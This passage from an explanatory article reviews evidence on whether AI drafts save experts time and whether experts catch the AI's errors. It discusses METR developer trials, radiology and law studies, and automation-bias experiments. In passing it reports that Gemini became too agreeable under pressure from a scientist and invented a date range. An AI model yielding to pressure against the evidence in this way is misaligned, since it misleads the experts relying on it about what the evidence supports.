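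However, a sentence counted as surviving if the final report had a sentence on the same theme, even if the meaning had changed. For example, the draft stated that scientists had reached a consensus that the circulation is weakening, largely because of human activity. The matching sentence in the final report says only that several lines of evidence suggest it may have weakened since the mid-20th century. The 93.9% retention rate therefore shows that the draft covered relevant topics, but it provides very little evidence about whether the draft's statements were right.

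The 58.3% also needs careful interpretation because it covers everything that was not in the first draft, including text that Gemini wrote later on instruction. The scientists used Gemini for about 80% of their revisions. Gemini estimated that the AI contributed a quarter of the content of the revisions, but nobody has validated that estimate.

All 13 scientists answered the multiple-choice questions in the survey afterwards:

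| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Speedup from the AI | 2–3 times: 7; 4–6 times: 1; 7–10 times: 1; more than 10 times: 4 |
| Mental burden of reviewing and editing, compared with writing from scratch | Lower: 8; same: 1; higher: 4 |
| Had to rewrite an AI-written section completely | Very frequently: 2; occasionally: 8; rarely: 2; never: 1 |
| Trusted the AI to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence | Mostly: 4; somewhat, with heavy verification: 5; not at all: 4 |
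| The first draft narrowed their thinking | Agree: 4; neutral: 6; disagree: 3 |
| The final report | Ready for peer review: 0; needs minor polish: 8; neutral: 3; needs a significant overhaul: 2 |

Everyone reported at least a two- to threefold speedup, but the survey offered no option between that and "no speedup". A scientist who thought the AI had cut the time by a third, a 1.5x speedup, had to report either no speedup or at least a doubling. Scientists were also asked to quantify "the speedup provided by the AI assistant", which presupposes that there was one.

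The estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI are unreliable as well. Only nine scientists gave one, and the estimates ranged from 16 hours to more than 300. The question asked about an individual contribution, but many answered for the whole group. Most estimates were around 100 to 200 hours. Compared with the 46.5 hours logged, that implies a speedup of 2.1 to 4.3 times, which is much closer to the seven lowest answers about speedup than to the four above ten times. One scientist estimated that a contribution logged at two hours would have taken 16 without AI, so individual speedups may have varied widely.

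The logged time may also be too short, because it leaves out work done outside the tool, such as offline proofreading, and the time spent collecting about 1,660 papers before the scientists began. But it may include some idle time, which would make it too long. None of the scientists thought the report was ready for peer review, so anyone who estimated how long a finished assessment would take was comparing that estimate with the time logged for an unfinished one.

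The corrections are the most informative part of the study. Buck and colleagues and the survey responses describe several kinds:

- **Overconfidence.** Besides the claim of consensus, the draft had medium confidence that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times. The final report distinguishes the observed recent weakening from its cause, and has low confidence that human activity alone explains a long-term decline.
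- **Missing evidence.** The draft left out measurements suggesting that the circulation has been more stable than scientists used to think. The scientists added these and other sources, and the number of references rose from 26 to 67.
- **Numbers.** When sources gave different ranges, for example for how much temperatures would fall after a collapse, Gemini sometimes took one number from one source or listed the ranges without combining them.
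- **Giving in to pressure.** When a scientist insisted on a study with conflicting results, Gemini could give it far more space than the evidence justified. Eight of the 13 had seen the AI being too agreeable.
- **Tone and invented details.** The scientists replaced words such as "catastrophic" with more precise ones, and removed a made-up date range for the evidence.

The scientists most often asked for a way to trace every statement in future high-stakes assessments to its original source. One wanted an expert to sign off on each sentence.

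The study had no control group that wrote the same report without AI. It covered one topic, and Gemini changed from version 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro Preview after the outline. The 13 scientists who rated the tool also co-wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff, so they had an interest in the project's success. They still criticized the tool, and their criticisms are more credible than the speedup because they concern things the scientists saw for themselves.

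### What ratings add to timing

Ratings and comments can reveal effort that timing doesn't measure. Four of Buck's 13 scientists found reviewing and editing more mentally demanding than writing from scratch, although all 13 said the AI had made them faster. Comments can also explain why a task took longer. One of Kuang's evaluators noticed a problem in a video but, to avoid typing, waited for the assistant to describe it. No suggestion came, so the evaluator had to watch the segment again and write the description.

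People can judge some aspects of their own work well. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), developers who rated their performance higher did perform better, and those who reported more effort did worse, with or without AI. But people can misjudge how long the same job would have taken without AI. Developers in METR's timed trial felt faster with AI but worked slower. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) likewise reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, where it found no evidence that AI saved time or effort. The figure of nearly 40% of saved time lost to rework is also weak evidence, because Workday (2026), a software vendor, got it by surveying 3,200 employees and leaders rather than timing any work, according to HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds*.

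A comment that AI helped doesn't prove that the AI did anything. *AI Washing* used a placebo AI, but most participants who received it reported noticing some form of AI support, and they generally liked it.

Ratings also can't establish that the finished work is correct. As experts come to trust a tool and check it less, it can seem better than it is. By the fifth session of Kuang's study, about two-thirds of the participants were accepting or editing suggestions as they appeared, hardly pausing the video. One said they no longer double-checked the experienced assistant. People using it this way gave it a median score of 9 out of 10, although it had missed about a quarter of the problems on the researchers' list.

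## Timing the work and marking the result

To find out whether AI drafts save time or improve the finished work, researchers have to time experts working with and without the drafts, and have other experts mark the results.

### Setting up a trial

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether AI-written research memos help its lawyers. It could toss a coin for each memo to decide whether the lawyer may use the model, so that only chance could make one group of memos harder than the other. If the lawyers chose instead, they would probably use the model on the memos that suit it, and a difference in time could come from the memos themselves.

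The firm needs a list of the memos before the first toss, because AI could inflate a count of memos per week. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in earlier studies of programmers, which counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because code can be wordier and a programmer can split one change into several.

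Before each toss, the lawyer should also estimate how long the memo would take by hand. One group will sometimes get harder memos by chance, and the firm can use the estimates to correct for that.

A trial can randomly assign lawyers, instead of individual memos, to work with or without the model. Assigning by memo compares each lawyer's work with and without the model, so a few slow lawyers can't distort the result and the trial needs fewer people. But a lawyer who learns about a line of cases from the model may use it later in a memo written without the model, and one who dreads writing a certain memo unaided may leave it off the list of memos to be randomized. Assigning by lawyer largely avoids both problems, though lawyers who rely on the model may refuse to join a trial in which they could lose it altogether.

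The recorded time has to include all the work the AI draft creates: explaining the task, waiting, checking, repairing, and dealing with drafts the lawyer throws away. It should also include any changes a supervising partner asks for. If timing stopped when the lawyer first called the memo finished, the trial would favor whichever method produces more memos that the partner sends back.

Lawyers who don't know which memos began as AI drafts then mark them all, counting errors separately from their overall judgment. The firm compares the groups as the coin toss assigned them. A memo in the AI group stays there even if the lawyer chose not to use the model, because moving it would let lawyers' choices affect which memos are compared. The result is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if lawyers often choose not to.

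### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR's first trial followed most of this plan. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years and had made about 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, broke up anything that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided which tasks they could use AI on. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and were paid $150 an hour.

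On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Those were leading models in early 2025 and are now several generations old. The developers typically recorded their screens, sent the finished code through their project's normal review, and reported how much time they had spent before and after the review.

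The trial had no blind marking and relied on the projects' own reviewers to judge the code. They hold every change to a high standard before merging it, so developers who submitted careless work usually had to spend more time on it later. Becker and colleagues found that the quality of the submitted code was similar in both groups, with only a minor difference in the time spent after review. Such reviewers are a reasonable substitute for blind marking where they exist, but a hospital or law firm often has nobody who would send back a subtly wrong report.

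The main result is the percentage change in the expected time $T$:

$$S = \frac{E[T \mid \text{AI allowed}]}{E[T \mid \text{AI not allowed}]} - 1$$

Dividing the raw averages gives an increase of 34%, but the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma \log F$$

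where $A$ is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and $F$ is the developer's own forecast of the time the task would take without AI. The effect of AI is then $e^{\beta} - 1$, which came to 19%. The interval around it runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but says little about its size.

Nobody expected this, including the people it happened to:

| Source | Change in time with AI |
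|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken 80. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 in both groups, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI changed the time a task took. A developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way, which may be why weeks of experience left their estimate of AI's effect almost unchanged.

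### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled developers' activity in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours from 74 tasks for analysis. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. There was also no activity on the screen for a larger share of the time.

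Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI tasks, and waiting took 4%. On a 119-minute task, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting. Neither is large alone, but prompting and idle time add to them, and developers who already knew what to write had little coding time to save.

Much of the reviewing produced no code that developers kept. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, often after reading, testing or modifying them. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code.

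The developers also knew unwritten things about their projects that the model couldn't access. One explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers rated as familiar. They gave more favorable accounts of using AI on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change) thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI.

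Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who noticed it slowing them down would presumably have stopped using it. For this reason, Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and the unwritten knowledge it lacked. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower pace.

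The evidence was weaker for two other explanations of the slowdown. One was that developers spent the extra time doing more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but chance could easily explain that difference, and those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. The other was cheating, which was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings.

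### The learning-curve objection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suspected that the developers in the trial were still learning to use Cursor. Of the 16 developers, 56% had never used it before, and the only one with more than 50 hours' experience of it worked faster with AI. If the skill takes that long to learn, a trial of beginners would be weak evidence of what the tool can do.

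Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that studies reporting speedups had used people with similar or less experience, so inexperience can't explain why this one came out differently. More than 90% of the developers had prompted language models before. The trial's data also fit the objection poorly, since AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. One fast developer could easily be an exception for some other reason. Rush accepted, though, that people may acquire some skills only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test.

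Rush also raised a problem with the baseline. Developers who have relied on AI for years may have become worse at working without it. A trial would then show a larger benefit from AI, even if they were no faster with it than they once were without it.

### A second trial, and the tasks people kept out of it

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task by themselves for some time. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

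| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks that it probably did and that these figures understate how much, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the trial.

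More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants wanted to help update the figures but "really" liked using AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would save 5 minutes on each of seven tasks and 80 minutes on each of the other three, for a total of 275 of 1,000 minutes, or 27.5%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, even if a fair coin decides which of the remaining tasks are done with AI.

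Some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the times for the completed ones would understate how long the work takes without AI.

METR itself contributed by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Timing had also become harder, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else for half an hour has no obvious way to say how long the first task took. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, or the number of tests and amount of documentation, differed between the two conditions, so the times aren't always for the same product.

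METR calls the data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement since early 2025, which seems right. It is fairly clear that the estimates are too low, but nobody timed the missing tasks, so the true saving could be a little higher or much higher.

### Felt speed and valuable work

People's own estimates have risen much faster than the measurements. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. A threefold speedup would cut the time for a task by 67%, while the favorable end of the interval for the returning developers in the second trial is a 38% cut.

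The two figures needn't contradict each other, because they can refer to different tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the researcher can truthfully report an enormous speedup. But the project hardly needs the dashboard, and the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI. Trials with a task list fixed beforehand tend to leave out such work, while surveys about how much faster people work with AI often include it.

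METR therefore also asked three questions about how much more value people were producing with AI. One was how long equally valuable work would have taken without it. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of the questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

These answers may also be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could review public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

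In early 2025, felt and measured speed differed by about 40 percentage points, which shows that experienced professionals can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. That figure is not a reliable correction for every self-report. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment using the same people and the same measure, and the gap may be larger or smaller for people who use today's agents.

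Checking memory against logs takes less effort but has a similar weakness. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. Like the dashboard, some of those tasks were probably worth doing only because AI made them quick.

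### One task for everybody

If people won't work without AI, a trial can give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, every participant had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Each had eight hours of active working time, and participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

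Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. With this design, nobody can hold back a task, no expert has to mark the script because a computer can time it, and nobody has to do eight hours of work by hand.

But the trial measures the gain from one model to the next, so a manager can't use it to judge whether either beats working alone. A script's running time is also unusually easy to compare. Legal memos can't be ranked this way, so a version of the trial for lawyers would again need blind markers.

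*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an earlier trial that also used a fixed task. Programmers had to write a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested lines of code and whole functions. According to Becker and colleagues, the programmers with Copilot were 56% faster. They point out that the task came with automatic tests visible to the programmers, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar servers. Hardly any of the difficulties that slowed METR's developers could arise in this trial, because the project had no history that the programmers needed to know.

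### Reports on scans

Radiology has many more studies than software but weaker designs. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. They rated none at low risk of bias, 15 at moderate risk, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. They classified 68 as retrospective or technical validation, 28 as nonrandomized comparisons, and only five as prospective studies or studies in real use.

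Huang, Zhu and Ni had high concern about blinding in 61 of the 68 validation studies, meaning that the experts who judged the reports may have known which ones came from a model. They also had high or serious concern about how all 68 studies handled failed reports. If a model produces nothing usable for five scans in a hundred and the study drops those five, its average covers only the cases where the model worked. A radiologist in a clinic would have waited for those five drafts and then had to dictate the reports.

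Most of the research doesn't address correction. In 66 of the 101 studies, the model wrote reports on its own, and in 15, a clinician worked with the draft as it developed. Eleven studies provided usable evidence on workload, but the reviewers couldn't combine any of their results because of how the studies measured it.

Two of those studies seem to point in opposite directions:

- In a 2026 study of brain MRI scans, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, about 13%, and improved diagnostic performance. Junior radiologists benefited more.
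- In a 2024 study, a model drafted the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Editing it took 18.3 seconds compared with 12.2 for the radiologist baseline, and radiologists changed 12.3 words instead of 5.7.

The first study timed the reading of a scan and the second timed the editing of a text, so the 8 seconds gained and the 6 seconds lost shouldn't be combined. In the second study's baseline, radiologists also changed nearly six words, so they appear to have been editing a colleague's impression rather than writing one from scratch. If so, the study shows that the model's text needed more correction than a colleague's, but not whether editing it was faster than writing from scratch.

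The hospital study by Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues addresses the question more directly, because it timed radiologists documenting X-rays in their daily work. The average time fell from 189 seconds without an AI draft to 160 with one, about 15%, and blinded graders found no significant difference in accuracy or text quality. The study wasn't randomized, so differences between the X-rays or the radiologists could account for some of the 29-second difference.

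Marking needs as much care as timing. In one large chest X-ray study in the review, readers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They judged that 11.3% of the AI reports contained a false finding, against 9.7% for radiologists, and that 18.5% missed something, against 17.8%. These rates look close, but a hospital would also want to know which findings were false or missed. The percentages come from 8,580 ratings in each group, but several readers rated the same reports, so the figures are less precise than they would be with 8,580 independent cases.

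*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer evaluation, covering more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, in which clinicians drafted their reports with Aidoc's First Read software. Clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. Yesil gives no starting rates, so the number of discrepancies prevented is unclear. A 45% fall would prevent 4.5 discrepancies per hundred scans if the starting rate were 10 per hundred, but only 0.45 if it were 1 per hundred.

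Yesil also doesn't say who paid for the evaluation, whether scans were randomly chosen to come with a draft, or how long the reports took, and notes that drafting has not yet been shown to save time in real clinics. If the discrepancies fell because radiologists spent longer on each scan, a hospital might still want the software, but its radiologists would need more time to achieve the added accuracy.

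### Memos by law students

The best-known legal trials used random assignment, but their participants were students. In 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, timed their work and graded the results blind. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Upper-level law students did six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on documents it retrieves. This time both tools improved the quality of the work as well. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% depending on the tool and task. Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analyses but also handed in some invented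 material. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as those who worked without AI.

A practising lawyer would probably gain less than a student on routine matters, because the lawyer already knows much of what the model offers a student. The lawyer might also catch more of the information the model makes up. Both are guesses until somebody runs the same trial in a law firm and includes the time the partner spends on corrections.

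### Why the results differ

| Study | People and work | What chance decided | Time counted | Result with AI, or with the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | Programmers, one small new program | Who had AI | Time to finish | 56% faster |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, own projects | Which tasks allowed AI | All work, including changes after review | 19% longer |
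| METR, second trial | 57 developers, own projects | Which tasks allowed AI | Self-reported, unclear with several agents | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) |
| METR, fixed task | One script for everybody | Which model people had | Active human time | Same result in 4.4 hours instead of 8 |
| Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues | Radiologists, daily X-rays | Nothing | Documentation | 15% less |

Better models are the obvious explanation for the change between METR's two trials. The best evidence comes from the returning developers, since the same kind of people went from 19% slower to 18% faster. But only ten came back, they chose different tasks, and both intervals include task times 2% to 9% longer. The fixed-task pilot is cleaner evidence that newer models speed people up, at least on work that a computer can score.

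Familiarity with the material also seems to matter. METR's first developers lost the most time on the tasks they knew best, and junior radiologists gained more than senior ones. But the new developers in METR's second trial don't fit this pattern. They came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones where AI should have helped more, yet they saved 4% of their time, less than the developers who had also taken part in the first trial. With intervals this wide, the difference could be chance, or the developers with the most to gain may have chosen not to take part.

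Whether an AI tool saves time can depend on how a trial defines time. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, answers email for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 30 minutes checking and repairing the code. The developer's active time falls by a third, to 40 minutes, but the task takes 90 minutes from start to finish, 50% longer than by hand. A firm that pays by the hour cares about active time, while a client waiting for the fix cares about elapsed time. A trial can measure both by recording them separately, but the drop in active time is a saving only if the email was useful work.

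## Whether experts notice the errors

Experts who work from AI drafts can miss most of the model's mistakes and still be as accurate on average as they were before, because good drafts improve their work on other cases. To find out how well experts correct the model, researchers have to look separately at the cases where it was wrong.

### Why a draft makes its own errors harder to find

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. Suppose a lawyer would value a claim at $200,000 unaided, but a draft puts it at $400,000. The lawyer sees that this is too high, finds good reasons to cut it and stops at $320,000. The correction is real, and the lawyer may feel thorough, but the valuation is still $120,000 higher than it would have been without the draft.

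Fluent writing may also mislead. An unsure trainee often writes hesitantly, which helps the supervisor see where to look, but a model's wrong paragraphs can read as smoothly as its right ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. There is better evidence that explanations can mislead. A reader can agree with each step of an explanation without going back to the patient. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarizes a review of 45 studies, which found that giving reasons for a suggestion can lead clinicians to trust wrong recommendations too much.

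A draft also affects where the expert looks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. A lawyer could confirm all eight cases cited in an AI-drafted memo and never search for a ninth that defeats its argument.

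Finally, reviewers may accept errors because correcting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to review emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures. Most experts who review drafts also have to correct the errors they find.

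### Planting known errors

Since experts can't report the errors they missed, researchers can plant known errors and count how many the experts catch.

A law firm could take 60 old research memos whose right conclusions its senior lawyers have agreed on. For each memo it prepares a sound draft and a faulty one, which differ only in a single mistake of a kind the model really makes. Chance then decides whether a lawyer gets the sound draft, the faulty draft or no draft, and no lawyer sees the same memo twice. Suppose the results are:

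| What the lawyer received | Final memos with the right conclusion |
|---|---|
| No draft | 70% |
| Sound draft | 90% |
| Faulty draft | 45% |

Lawyers with a faulty draft are wrong 55% of the time, compared with 30% for lawyers with no draft, so the faulty draft adds 25 percentage points to the error rate. Without the no-draft group, the firm couldn't separate the effect of the draft from the difficulty of the memos.

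The last two rows are *conditional accuracies*, meaning the expert's accuracy given that the model was right or wrong:

$$q_1 = \Pr(\text{expert right} \mid \text{model right}), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(\text{expert right} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

If the model is right on a share $p$ of cases, the expert's overall accuracy is

$$p\,q_1 + (1 - p)\,q_0$$

When 80% of the drafts are sound, the lawyers get 81% of memos right, compared with 70% when they work alone, although they do much worse on the faulty drafts. If fewer than about 56% of the drafts were sound, the lawyers would do better without them.

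Both numbers matter. A lawyer who distrusted every draft might have an excellent $q_0$ but would gain nothing from the sound drafts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them than without them.

Realistic tests of whether experts notice planted errors are hard to run. If the model's real error rate is 5%, a test needs 1,000 drafts to include 50 planted errors at that rate, and even then a catch rate of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. Most researchers plant errors far more often, which may make participants more watchful than usual.

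### People who corrected fewer errors with help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both conditional accuracies on a large scale. They used 3,957 items that had known answers and that current models often get wrong, rather than planting errors. Some items were factual questions, and others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

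The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments. Three people answered each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. In the first condition, they worked alone. In the second, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers.

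| Items answered correctly | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates | Alone | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong ($q_0$) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items the model got right ($q_1$) | about 76% | about 84% | about 78% | about 89% |

The two "alone" columns describe the same human answers. The first groups them by whether Sonnet was right, and the second by whether Gemini was. The last row follows from the other figures in the paper.

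Seeing the candidates barely changed people's overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. People working alone got roughly 500 of these right, while people who saw the candidates got about 280. They gained about 190 right answers on the other items, which nearly offset the loss of about 220 corrections. When people judged a robot's plans, help made them better at approving safe plans but worse at rejecting detailed, unsafe ones. People working alone judged 89.7% of these unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% with the candidates and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

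To try to prevent this, Shi and colleagues showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, so nothing on the screen marked its first choice. Even so, when that choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of deception questions and 16% of the time on a set about which of two replies a user preferred.

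One deception question concerned a trading agent that bought shares after an insider tip and then mentioned the tip in its report. All three people working alone correctly judged the report not deceptive. All three who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, but were less confident than the first group. They seem to have given the model's answer despite doubting it.

In the third condition, people had little left to work out for themselves. On a set of questions about world cultures, Gemini had already filled in answers to 96% of the smaller questions. For one pair of replies to a worried writer, a smaller question was which reply was more empathetic. Gemini filled in "Option B" there and again for the better reply overall. All three raters who saw these answers chose B, though all three people working alone had correctly chosen A. Working through a series of questions can feel like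 careful checking even when each question leads toward the same wrong answer, as happened here.

#### The unused 12.7%

Sonnet got 34.7% of the items wrong. People working alone answered 36.7% of those correctly, or 12.7% of all items. Shi and colleagues call this 12.7% the *opportunity*. Replacing Sonnet's answers with the human ones on exactly those items would raise its score from 65.3% to 78.0%, but the opportunity goes unused because nobody knows in advance which items they are. With the candidates on screen, the opportunity fell to about 7%.

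Some of the 12.7% is probably luck. Around half the items had only two possible answers, and random guessing would correct half of Sonnet's errors on those items. Guessing also makes the fall in $q_0$ look more reasonable, because a rater with no idea of the answer does well to copy a model that is right two-thirds of the time, even though this gives up some lucky corrections. With Gemini's help, people lost about 210 corrections but gained about 290 right answers, so they did better overall. But a reviewer who only copies the model gives no protection against its errors.

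These results need care for two other reasons. Shi and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific and paid them $15 for about an hour, so the raters were not specialists reviewing work in their own field. The comparisons are also observational, because the researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment. The groups may therefore have differed in ways that affected their accuracy.

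Finally, the table sorts items by the model's separate benchmark answer, which could differ from the advice on the screen. On two sets of factual questions, the benchmarked models could search the web, but the assistants could not. On one of these sets, which had 300 items, Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26 points. Without that set, they would have raised overall accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it slightly.

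### Teachers who could see the right mark

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list labelled each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

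The study randomly labelled the suggested mark as coming from a colleague or from an AI. The mark was also randomly either too harsh (four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so the work deserved 2). The teachers then gave their own mark.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
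|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

With the harsh mark, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with the human label, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. With the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference.

Because the exercise and the suggested mark were identical, the 0.30-point difference measures deference to AI about as cleanly as an experiment can. The effect is real but small compared with the 1.38 points by which teachers missed the fair mark when they thought a colleague had set the 5, so most of the error had nothing to do with AI. Anchoring probably explains much of it, but no group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the error may come from the teachers' own marking habits. Silicon Canals points out that a habit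 of marking generously would bring teachers closer to 8 in the harsh version and take them further from 2 in the lenient one.

It isn't clear why the AI label made teachers more likely to leave a mark alone only when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and their analysis attributes much of the effect to how able teachers thought the grader was. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, so a high opinion of the AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so those who had left a mark alone had a reason to rate its grader highly.

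The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that familiarity with technology protects people.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Diagnosis is closer to the work experts do with a model's draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional sources as well as recommendations from GPT-4o, an older model. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

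| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The averages understate the harm from the errors, because half the cases in the second group had no errors. If both groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group's first choice was right on about 62% of the altered ones. Only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

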